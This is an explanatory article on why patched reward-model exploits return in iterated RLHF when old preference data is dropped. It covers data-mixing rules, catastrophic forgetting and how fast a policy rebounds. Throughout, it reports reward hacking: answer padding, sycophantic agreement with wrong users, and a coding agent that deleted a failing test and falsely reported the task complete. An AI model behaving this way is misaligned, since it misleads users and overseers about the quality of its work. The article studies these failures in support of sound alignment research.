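# How patched reward exploits return when old preference data is discarded

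## Reward models, exploits and the choice of data for retraining

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgements of quality. People cannot read every answer generated during this training, so developers first train a reward model, an AI model that learns to predict which answers people prefer, and then use its scores in place of human judgements. The reward model makes errors, and the assistant can learn to exploit them. Developers patch an exploit by labelling examples of it, adding them to the training data and retraining the reward model. The patch can stop working if a later retraining leaves those examples out.

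Suppose a reward model overvalues long answers. The assistant learns to pad its answers by restating the question, adding background that nobody asked for and closing with a summary. Developers collect pairs of answers in which annotators prefer a short version to a padded one, and retrain the reward model on them. The reward model now scores padding lower, and the answers get shorter. A few weeks later, the developers find that the assistant flatters users by agreeing with them when they are wrong. They collect pairs about flattery and, to save time and computing, retrain on those pairs alone. None of the new pairs shows annotators rejecting a padded answer. In most of them the better answer is also the longer one, because correcting a user takes more words than agreeing. The new reward model scores flattery low and length high, so it rewards padding again.

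### The training loop

This example uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting preferences, training the reward model and optimising the policy. The policy is the AI system being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. Developers have usually fine-tuned it on examples of good answers before the first step.

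The policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and annotators mark the better one. These labelled pairs are the preference data. The reward model starts as a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score.

A formula links scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write R(y0) and R(y1) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers the first is then

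P(y0 preferred to y1) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y1) − R(y0)))

If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the exponent is −1 and the probability that the first is preferred is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

Training adjusts the reward model to give the annotators' choices a higher probability. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. For example, if the model scores a padded answer 2 and a concise answer 1, it gives the concise answer a 27% chance of being chosen. If the annotator chose the concise answer, the loss is 1.31, compared with 0.31 had the annotator chosen the padded one. Training on this pair therefore lowers the padded answer's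 score and raises the concise answer's. A patch uses enough such pairs to reverse the order of the scores. The total loss includes only the pairs in the training set, so if none of them bears on padding, padding has no direct effect on the loss.

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) raises the probability of answers that score well. The score is only part of the target. For a prompt x and an answer y, the algorithm maximises

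R(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer and π0(y|x) the probability that the original policy gave to it. An answer that has become much more probable than it was at the start loses points, and the constant β sets how many. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and so this term has the name KL penalty. It can be very light. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001 in their experiments, at which an answer a hundred times likelier than before loses less than a thousandth of a point.

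### What the policy exploits

An exploit is a kind of output that the reward model scores highly but people would judge to be bad. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), sorts exploits by what they take advantage of, from surface style to the tests and tools around the model. Padding exploits surface style. People approve of long answers often enough for a reward model to learn the connection, and adding words is easier than reasoning better. Length bias is also a commonly reported form of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while true quality falls.

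Sycophancy, or flattering the user, exploits annotators' liking for agreement. Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had one language model play a stubborn and mistaken user for up to 25 turns. Every model tested gave way more often as the conversation went on. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it often still contained the correct position when the model conceded in its answer. Those concessions were not due to ignorance, and a learned habit of pleasing the user can explain them.

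Coding agents can also tamper with the tests that check their work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions. In one of them, an agent asked to update a set of tests deleted one that was failing and declared the conversion complete. A reward model that reads such a summary without checking the files may well score it highly. In coding, though, the training score often comes directly from the tests, without a learned reward model. Developers then have to repair the tests, and the choice of preference data does not matter.

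Exploits can also be too odd for anyone to foresee, in which case developers can label examples only after the exploit has appeared. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models trained on those scores began to mention such creatures habitually, and that their outputs were then used to fine-tune newer models.

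A fixed reward model will eventually be exploited if the policy is optimised against it hard enough. The reward model learned from answers that the original policy tended to write, and its scores become less reliable as optimisation moves the policy's answers further from that training data. Optimisation also raises the probability of high-scoring answers whether they are good or overrated, and once the policy has made the easy improvements, an overrated answer is often the easiest way to raise the score further. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that overrated answers always exist because a single number cannot represent everything people care about, so a valid proof and an invented one may receive the same score. The KL penalty slows the policy's drift but does not correct the scores. A strict penalty or an early stop can prevent an exploit from taking hold, but it also prevents some genuine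 improvement.

The newest systems still cheat, some of them often. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on 25 scenarios that measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates of 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found that every model it examined attempted to cheat, with no clear trend by capability, and attributes much of the variation to how developers trained each model. All of these tests are on finished systems, so they do not show whether developers never patched a flaw or patched it and it came back.

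### Retraining in rounds

Developers therefore retrain the reward model as the policy changes. A round is one cycle of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy against it. The latest policy writes the answers for the new preference data, so annotators see its recently learned behaviour, including exploits. The new reward model therefore learns from the kind of answer it will have to score. Developers can also add examples of a known exploit.

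From the second round on, developers have more than one set of preference data and must choose which data to train the next reward model on. There are three main rules: "replace" uses only the latest round, "accumulate" uses all rounds together, and "sample" draws a mixture of fixed size from all rounds. Wolf and colleagues' experiments use 1,000 prompts per round. Suppose that 100 of the pairs from round 1 form a patch against padding, that no later round contains any such pairs, and that sampling draws equally from every round. The patch then fares as follows under each rule:

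| Rule | Training pairs in round 4 | Patch pairs among them | Training pairs in round 10 | Patch pairs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Accumulate | 4,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Sample | 1,000 | about 25 | 1,000 | about 10 |

Accumulating keeps every example, but the compute needed to train the reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Sampling keeps the compute constant but retains fewer of the patch's examples over time. By round 10 the patch makes up 1% of the data under either rule, though accumulating still has all 100 of its examples. Replacing uses no more compute than sampling, but it discards the whole patch the next time the reward model is retrained. Accumulating did best when Wolf and colleagues compared the three rules.

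Developers also choose the reward model's starting weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. With a fresh start, they return to the same original checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) every round, as Wolf and colleagues did. With a warm start, they continue from last round's reward model. Under the replace rule, this choice determines how the penalty on padding can be lost. A reward model with a fresh start trains only on the flattery pairs, so it never learns the penalty. One with a warm start begins the round with the penalty in its weights, and further training may or may not remove it.

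### Forgetting and rehearsal

A network that trains further on new data alone can lose what it learned earlier, a problem researchers have studied since the 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, drew attention to it with an arithmetic experiment. They trained a small network until it correctly answered 17 sums that involve adding one, and then trained it on 17 sums that involve adding two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five trials of the new training, to 1% after five more trials, and to zero by 15 trials. Such a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so changing them to fit the new sums disturbs what it learned about the old ones.

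A reward model built on a large language model differs greatly from that network and might forget less. French describes later work in which the interference disappeared after researchers pre-trained the network on a random sample from a highly structured domain, and language is highly structured. However, size and pre-training have not eliminated the problem. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, describes today's deep networks as almost wholly unable to learn one thing after another without such losses.

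Rehearsal, which Robins described in 1995, is the oldest remedy still in wide use. It mixes stored old examples into the new training data so that the network keeps training on what it learned earlier. Accumulating and sampling are both forms of rehearsal when the reward model has a warm start. With a fresh start, the reward model has to relearn the penalty from the old examples each time. Choosing which examples to store is a separate problem with its own literature.

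### What an exploit needs in order to return

A patched exploit returns only if three conditions hold. The first is that the new training data no longer includes comparisons in which the exploit loses to a better answer. Discarding the old data makes this likely, and so does the patch's success. If the exploit was padding, for example, a policy that has stopped padding gives annotators few padded answers to mark down. New data can still fill the gap by chance, for instance if some pairs about flattery also compare a rambling answer with a concise one.

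The exploit returns only if the new reward model has also stopped penalising it, and discarding the old examples does not guarantee that. A reward model initialised from the old one may keep the penalty, and one trained from scratch may learn a similar penalty from pairs on other subjects. Padding is rewarded again only if the scores shift enough for a padded answer to outscore a concise one.

Finally, the policy has to produce the exploit again. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that the policy produces, so a high score for padding has no effect while the policy never pads. If the policy still pads once in a thousand answers, the algorithm can reinforce those answers. Some developers begin each round's optimisation from the original policy, a practice known as policy restart. In the example, that policy has never trained against the patch, and it starts from the same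 point as when it first learned to pad.

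## How the reward model loses a penalty

A reward model that rewards padding again has forgotten its patch only if it had a warm start, where training on the new pairs overwrites the old penalty. A reward model trained from a fresh start never learned the penalty, so it repeats the first model's error. Techniques that protect old weights can therefore preserve the penalty only with a warm start.

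### A fresh start brings back the original error

A reward model with three weights is enough to show how this works. It scores an answer as

R(y) = wQ × quality + wA × A + wB × B

where A is 1 if the answer uses exploit A (padding, say) and 0 if it does not, and B does the same for exploit B (flattery). The starting weights are +1 for quality, +1 for A and +0.8 for B, so the reward model is right about quality and wrong about both exploits. Suppose also that the policy uses one exploit at a time, always the one with the higher weight, and uses neither if neither weight is positive.

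The policy pads first, because padding pays more. To patch this, the developers collect pairs of answers that differ only in padding, and annotators choose the unpadded one. Developers can make such pairs deliberately: *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes adding counterfactual examples, each aimed at one specific bias, to a preference model's training data. Each training step on a pair changes the weights by

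η × (1 − p) × (features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer)

where η is the step size and p is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the annotator's choice. The two answers have the same quality and the same value of B, so only the weight on A moves. The reward model at first gives the unpadded answer a 27% chance, and with a step size of 1 the first step takes 0.73 off the weight. Later steps are smaller because the prediction has improved. The weight goes from +1 to 0.27, −0.30, −0.72 and then −1.05. Unanimous labels would keep pushing it down, so the example stops training at about −1.

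The other two weights have not changed. A feature that is the same in both answers of every pair gets no gradient, however common it is. If both answers in every pair flatter the user equally, flattery adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out.

Flattery now pays 0.8 and padding costs 1, so the policy turns to flattery. The developers respond with pairs that differ only in flattery. From here the outcome depends on the data rule and the starting weights:

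| Reward model | Replace, fresh start | Accumulate, fresh start | Replace, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A +1, B +0.8; policy uses A | A +1, B +0.8; policy uses A | A +1, B +0.8; policy uses A |
| After round 1 | A −1, B +0.8; policy uses B | A −1, B +0.8; policy uses B | A −1, B +0.8; policy uses B |
| After round 2 | A +1, B −1; policy uses A | A −1, B −1; policy uses neither | A −1, B −1; policy uses neither |
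| After round 3 | A −1, B +0.8; policy uses B | A −1, B −1; policy uses neither | A −1, B −1; policy uses neither |

Under the replace rule with a fresh start, the two exploits alternate as long as the developers keep patching only the latest one. Accumulating ends the alternation because the reward model trains on both sets of pairs. The warm start also ends it, without any old data, because the flattery pairs give the weight on padding no gradient, so it stays at −1.

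The alternation depends on every fresh reward model having the same error, which is less obvious than the example makes it seem. Wolf and colleagues give each fresh reward model a random final layer, which has no ready-made score for padding, so the error must come from the base model's internal representations or from the new pairs.

Base models can pass on a bias to the reward models built on them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "Love", more than those built on Meta's Llama, which leaned towards words about achievement and independence, such as "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own reward models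 on both bases with identical data and settings. During training on 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the other two.

If a reward model's preference for padding is as persistent as these preferences for particular words, a round of 1,000 pairs about something else will not remove it. This is an inference, since Christian and colleagues measured one-word answers about values and not exploits, and padding may be easier to unlearn.

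The assumption of one exploit at a time is more clearly false. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy to write a counsellor's replies using only a reward model's score. They then checked the replies for 20 patterns that the reward model appeared to overvalue, such as opening with "Okay" or stacking several questions together. By the end of training, more than 90% of replies showed at least one pattern, and the average reply showed more than four. With a policy like this, pairs collected to patch one exploit will often also differ in others. Some of those pairs may preserve an old penalty by accident, so the alternation in the table is stricter than we should expect in practice.

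Policies do move from one exploit to another, though. Baldo and colleagues used the patterns they had found to build about 15,000 new pairs, each matching a high-scoring clean reply with one that showed at least one pattern. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original examples and trained a new reward model. A policy trained on its scores improved on an outside benchmark for a while, then got worse as the scores kept rising, and the patterns it exploited were mostly different from the earlier ones. When the old data are kept, as they were here, and there are more than two exploits, the patch largely holds but the policy finds another exploit.

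### Why a successful patch disappears from new data

When each round's pairs come from the latest policy, a patch that works also removes padding from the new data. A pair can teach the reward model about padding only if one answer is padded and the other is not. If a share s of the policy's answers are padded, and the two answers in a pair are independent, the chance of such a pair is

2 × s × (1 − s)

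If the policy pads 50% of its answers, about 500 of the 1,000 pairs in a round contain one padded and one unpadded answer. At 1% about 20 do, and at 0.1% about two. Even those few may not teach the reward model to penalize padding, because annotators sometimes prefer the padded answer for its content. A dataset collected after a very successful patch therefore looks almost the same as one from a policy that never padded.

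The formula gives the same result when nearly every answer contains the exploit. In a second experiment, on creative writing, Baldo and colleagues found that almost all of the policy's stories contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. Two stories from that policy would rarely differ in whether they used the word, so ordinary comparisons between them would do little to discourage it. Developers would have to write or find stories without it. An exploit is easiest to patch from the policy's own answers when it is common but not universal.

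Baldo and colleagues also saw penalties disappear because they had worked. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for an undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one penalty to a list. A second language model checks every answer against the list, and each match lowers the answer's score by half a point. Dynalize removes a penalty if none of the answers sampled in a step triggers it.

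In the counselling experiment, the less common patterns vanished within a few steps, and the removal rule then dropped their penalties from the list. The most common patterns persisted at low rates until the end of training, so their penalties stayed. A patch that completely suppresses an exploit therefore also ends the supply of new evidence against it. The removal rule treats a pattern's absence as a sign that its penalty is no longer needed, but the pattern may be absent because the penalty is working. Dynalize is less exposed to this problem than the replace rule because it looks for patterns again every five steps and can restore a penalty soon after the behaviour returns. Developers who retrain a reward model in rounds have to wait until the next round to restore a penalty.

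In the meantime, routine accuracy tests may not show that the reward model has lost the penalty. If the test pairs also come from the latest policy, they contain as little padding as the training pairs, and the model can lose the penalty without getting any more of them wrong. Older test pairs may not help much. When Baldo and colleagues added their 15,000 pairs, the reward model's mean test accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, so losing the patch would probably change accuracy just as little.

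### How a warm start can overwrite a penalty

In the first example, the warm start kept both penalties because each exploit had its own weight. Real exploits are rarely this separate. For example, corrections tend to be longer than flattery, so a reward model trained to prefer corrections is partly learning to prefer longer responses.

For example, a reward model might have two weights, one for extra length and one for disagreeing with the user, which a patch has set to (−1, 0). Padding adds only length, so its direction is (1, 0) and it scores −1. In the new pairs, the preferred answer is much longer than the rejected one and also disagrees with the user, a difference of (0.8, 0.6). The developers want the preferred answer to score one point higher than the rejected one. It currently scores 0.8 lower, since 0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0 = −0.8, so the difference is 1.8 points short of the target.

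Every training step on these pairs moves the weights along (0.8, 0.6), because that is the only difference between the answers. The direction has length 1, so closing the gap takes a move of 1.8:

(−1, 0) + 1.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.44, 1.08)

The preferred answer now wins by exactly one point. Padding's score has risen from −1 to +0.44, although no pair contained a padded answer and an equally good short one. Part of the score that the reward model gives good corrections now comes from their length.

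The old and new labels did not force this result, since the weights (−1, 3) satisfy both, with padding at −1 and the new preferred answer ahead by one point. A reward model trained on both sets of pairs would learn these weights. Training on the new pairs alone gives (0.44, 1.08) instead, because those weights also fit the new pairs and are closer to the starting weights. Restarting from the original faulty weights of (1, 0) would be worse. The preferred answer already leads by 0.8 there, and raising that lead to one point gives (1.16, 0.12), which rewards padding more than the original weights did.

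The rule that training moves to the nearest weights that fit comes from Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* They studied linear models that learn one task after another by gradient descent, starting each task from the previous weights, and assumed that one set of weights could fit every task. They proved that with two tasks, a model is guaranteed not to forget, regardless of the labels, only if every angle between the tasks is 0 or 90 degrees. After one pass through both tasks, forgetting can be worst at angles in between. In the example, the angle between padding and the new direction is about 37 degrees.

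Their analysis also shows that, with a warm start, the worst possible forgetting shrinks towards zero as two tasks keep alternating. Suppose the developers in the example patch padding back to −1, then train on the same correction pairs again, and repeat. After successive rounds on corrections, padding scores +0.44, −0.08 and −0.41, so only the first round rewards padding. With a fresh start, each cycle would repeat the last one exactly.

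In a network with billions of weights nobody can read off the angle between two exploits, but the gradients give a similar measure. For a small training step on new data, the change in the loss on old data is approximately

−η × (gradient of the old loss · gradient of the new loss)

When the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss rises. Researchers call this gradient interference. In the example, the old pairs push the weight on length down and the new pairs push it up. By the end of the round, the loss on a pair in which a short answer beats a padded one rises from 0.31 to 0.94.

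Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the relationship in language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on benchmark questions it had answered wrongly, then retested it on those it had answered correctly. Among the retested questions whose gradients opposed the new training, they compared the most strongly opposed third with the least opposed third. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the most opposed third and 0.9% of the least opposed. Most other combinations of model and benchmark showed a similar pattern, but for one Llama model on medical questions the figures were nearly equal, at 12.6% and 11.1%.

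Yang and colleagues also found that between half and three quarters of the parameters typically contributed to forgetting, and that freezing those parameters almost eliminated it. Freezing also prevents forgetting in the two-weight example, where fixing the weight on length and training only the other leads to (−1, 3). However, developers need gradients on the old examples to find out which parameters conflict, and they cannot compute those gradients if they have discarded the old data.

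Reward models can also suffer this kind of loss. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) adapted robоts' reward models to new human preferences and named the problem catastrophic reward forgetting. One four-legged robot had learned to follow a person, and the new preferences were for walking on a particular side. Fine-tuning the whole reward model on the new preferences alone produced a policy that completed the original following task in 10% of trials, compared with 65% when the researchers froze the old weights and trained a small add-on. Training on old and new preferences together also preserved more of the original behaviour than training on the new ones alone in 11 of 12 simulated comparisons, although some of the differences were small relative to the noise. The reward models were networks with three hidden layers, trained on at most a few hundred new preferences, and they lost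 a skill rather than a penalty on an exploit.

### Overlap and model size in large networks

The evidence is mixed on whether a much larger reward model, which has more room to keep padding and flattery apart, would solve the problem. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, review earlier studies that disagree: one found that scale helps only pre-trained networks, another that extra width helps even networks trained from scratch, and a third that longer training removes the benefit.

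Their own explanation is based on feature learning, meaning how much a network's internal features change during training. When the features hardly change, the network behaves like a linear model, and the worked examples above describe it fairly well. In their experiments on image classifiers, widening the network reduced forgetting only where it also reduced feature learning. As they increased feature learning, forgetting stayed low up to a threshold that depended on how similar the tasks were, then rose sharply. For a reward model, this means that the overlap between two exploits can change during training. Training on flattery can alter the features that the penalty on padding relies on, even if the two exploits were well separated when the round began.

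Language models large enough to be useful still lose old abilities when they are trained on new tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions with supplied answers. The larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size, high accuracy on the new questions came with a substantial loss on older benchmarks.

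The same study found that the shift in a model's outputs on the new task, measured by KL divergence, is a good predictor of how much the model forgets. This shift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image network, where no measure of how far the weights had moved explained more than 58%. The linear example shows a similar pattern. Padding's score rises by the overlap times the shortfall, 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, so new pairs that the reward model already gets nearly right do little damage even when the overlap is large. A round that has to reverse many of the reward model's judgements is more dangerous. Shenfeld and colleagues have not yet explained why larger shifts in output disrupt older knowledge.

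Old knowledge can be lost even when it is absent from the new data, although absence protected the separate weights in the first example. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during further training to see where forgetting occurs. They traced it largely to the output embeddings (the weights that help set each token's probability) of tokens that rarely appear in the new text. Adjusting the optimiser to address this removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters. A reward model outputs a single score instead of token probabilities, so this weakness does not carry over to it. The finding is still a reason not to assume that a penalty is safe because the new pairs never touch on it.

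These studies show that large models can still forget, but none of them trained a reward model on one exploit after another, so they don't measure how often a warm start loses a patch. There is also some reason to expect the reward model to forget more than the policy. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and Shenfeld and colleagues both report that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because the model trains on its own outputs. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, while the reward model trains by supervised learning on fixed labelled pairs, so the policy may keep an old habit after the reward model has lost the penalty on it.

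## How the policy finds an old exploit again

Once the reward model no longer penalizes padding, how soon the policy pads again depends largely on whether it was restarted or continued from the previous round. A restarted policy has never trained against the patch, while a continued policy has, and may have either unlearned padding or only stopped using it.

### How a rare exploit becomes common

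Many language models now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares them. It reinforces each answer in proportion to

(score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy pads one answer in a thousand and writes 16 answers to each of 16 prompts per training step. The chance that a step contains at least one padded answer is 1 − 0.999^256, or about 23%, so the first is likely to appear within a few steps. If that padded answer scores 1 and the other 15 answers in its group score 0, the formula gives it a weight of 3.9, compared with 1 for each padded answer when half the group is padded. Training therefore reinforces a rare, high-scoring exploit especially strongly when it first appears.

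The starting rate is still a poor guide to how fast the exploit spreads. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs in which small Qwen models learned to solve coding problems under a reward with a known flaw. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers used the exploit. Some policies that exploited the flaw more often at the start took longer to reach onset, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times. Sampling more answers per prompt could make onset earlier. In the padding example, going from 16 answers per prompt to 64 raises the chance that a step includes at least one padded answer from 23% to 64%.

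The exploit also tended to start earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, where correct answers are rare and compete little with the exploit. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, saw this competition more directly in two small models. The models tried an exploit from the first step, mostly failed, and attempted genuine solutions for about 15 steps before returning to the exploit in a different form that worked. They returned sooner when the researchers limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. On easier problems, one of the two never returned. A policy that has stopped padding is therefore more likely to resume on prompts where it cannot easily earn a high score by answering well.

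An exploit can also spread from one prompt to others. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that gives each prompt a probability of producing a correct answer, an exploit or something else. It draws a batch of answers, updates the probabilities for every prompt and repeats. One term in the update represents how much reinforcing the exploit on one prompt raises its probability on others. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It then predicted the median onset of the exploit for eight unseen set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11%, while estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 24%. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four prompt orders, which delayed onset in real training by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders. Developers can therefore delay an exploit by changing the order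 of the prompts, even when the reward is still faulty.

### Restarted and continued policies

With unlimited training, a restarted and a continued policy would end up in the same place, provided that the KL penalty compares both with the same original policy. The training target, the score minus a KL penalty of strength β, has a single best policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to

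π0(y|x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

Suppose the original policy pads 20% of its answers, β is 0.5, and padding is the only thing that affects the score. If the patched reward model scores padded answers 2 points lower, the best policy pads about 0.5% of the time. If the reward model loses the penalty and scores them 1 point higher, that share rises to 65%. This optimum does not depend on the policy's history, but real training stops well short of it, so the starting point affects how much of the exploit returns within a round.

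A restarted policy repeats its original search. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a search can recover. They built 32 simulated environments from real regulations, leaving out the amendments that had later closed their loopholes. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to score well under these original rules, without asking it to look for loopholes, and it found 61% of the known ones on average. Sampling the same number of answers from the untrained model found 54%, so the original policy could probably already produce much of what training found. The model may also have read about some of these loopholes during pre-training. A restart is less risky when the repaired reward is still in place. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), most fresh policies performed close to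 the optimum, though one deteriorated with much longer training.

A continued policy may start with a far lower rate of padding. If it pads one answer in a million and writes 256 answers per step, it needs about 3,900 steps on average to produce one padded answer. At a padding rate of 3%, it would produce about eight in the first step.

### The rebound after 80 steps of correct rewards

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured how quickly a continued policy returns to its exploits. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming problems. The faulty reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete suite with three known weaknesses. The gold reward, which they treated as the truth, was the share it passed in a complete suite. An answer counted as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the faulty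 reward and less than 0.1 on the gold reward.

At first, the model learned to write better programs under the faulty reward. Its pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the incomplete suite climbed to 86%. The researchers counted exploitation as sustained once it reached 25% of answers at two consecutive checks, which happened at about step 164.

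At about step 180, when the exploit rate was 40%, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards. They trained one copy on the gold reward for 80 steps. Its exploit rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When they then restored the faulty reward, the copy reached the 25% threshold again in 22 steps, compared with 164 when training started from the original model.

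A restarted policy would probably also take about 164 steps to reach sustained exploitation. If each round lasted 100 steps, it would finish the round before reaching that level, whereas the continued policy would reach it in the first quarter. Restarting would therefore delay the exploit in this setting, but it would discard what the policy had learned in earlier rounds.

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the model could still recognise the flaws. At each checkpoint they showed it a fixed set of exploiting programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the replies. Before the switch to the gold reward, the model answered all three questions well for about 74% of the programs. After the switch the figure stayed near 73%, even as the exploit rate collapsed. Under random rewards, however, it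 fell over 70 steps towards 15%, the level for a model that had not learned to exploit.

The model had therefore stopped using the exploits but could still explain them, which may be why they returned quickly. Another possible reason is that 3% of answers still contained an exploit, which reinforcement learning could reinforce immediately. Restoring the faulty reward after random training would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers restored it only after gold training.

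The researchers also switched the faulty reward back on by hand, and both rewards came from tests rather than a learned reward model. The experiment therefore shows how fast a policy can return to an exploit once the exploit is rewarded again, but not how often retraining a reward model brings that reward back.

### Whether reinforcement learning erases old behaviour

Supervised training can also suppress a behaviour long before it erases the underlying ability. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that omitted some of its rules. The models soon produced almost no sequences that used the omitted rules, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in their input only after orders of magnitude more training. Halving the learning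 rate roughly doubled the time to suppression but quadrupled the time to erasure. Small updates may therefore stop a policy from using an old exploit while leaving its ability to do so almost intact.

Reinforcement learning might erase even less. Shenfeld and colleagues trained language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding correct answers without a KL penalty. As the models improved at these tasks, their performance on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. The researchers argue that training on its own answers keeps a model close to its original policy, whereas supervised training can pull it towards answers it would rarely have written. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the choice of outputs seems to matter more than the algorithm.

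Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute how far this protection extends. They argue that earlier studies used narrow tasks or old benchmarks that may have been in the base model's pre-training data. They instead trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence. With GSPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO, accuracy on a navigation task fell from 85.85% immediately after training on it to 43.20% after three more tasks. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 72.79% to 5.70%.

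The two studies agree that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. Their results differ partly because Shenfeld and colleagues measured broad abilities after training on one new task, whereas the other study measured navigation, a narrow skill the model had just learned. A learned exploit is more like the navigation skill, so later training could gradually remove it. Such losses can happen quickly. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), retraining a model on one problem cut its success on a related group it had mastered from 64 out of 64 attempts to 23. A policy can lose the habit of writing concisely just as easily, and it may then begin to pad a little before the reward model rewards padding.

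The studies also disagree about what predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues predict it from the shift in the model's outputs on the new task. *RL Forgets!* argues that the shift on old tasks matters instead, and that the shift on the new task approximates it well only when the tasks are similar. A KL penalty measured on this round's prompts may therefore do little to preserve the policy's behaviour on other prompts. For example, if a round uses only factual questions to patch flattery, the penalty does not directly limit changes in how the policy writes essays.

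None of these studies establishes whether a policy that has trained against an exploit has unlearned it. The rebound reported by Beigi and colleagues is more direct evidence, and it suggests that 80 steps of correct rewards can be too few to unlearn an exploit.

### Tracking each exploit across rounds

Padding can also reappear while the reward model still penalises it, so developers need to check whether the penalty has actually been lost. They can keep a fixed set of labelled pairs for each old exploit, outside the training data, and score the pairs with every new reward model. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response annotators chose. Developers who discard old training data would still have to keep these pairs.

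Suppose that developers patch padding in round 1, flattery in round 2 and invented sources in round 3, and keep 100 test pairs for each. The results might be:

| Reward model | Padding pairs | Flattery pairs | Invented-source pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| After round 1 | 96% | 36% | 41% |
| After round 2 | 58% | 95% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 34% | 90% | 93% |

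The padding column shows that the patch worked at first and then stopped working. By round 3, the reward model scores the padded answer higher in about two thirds of the pairs, almost as often as before the patch.

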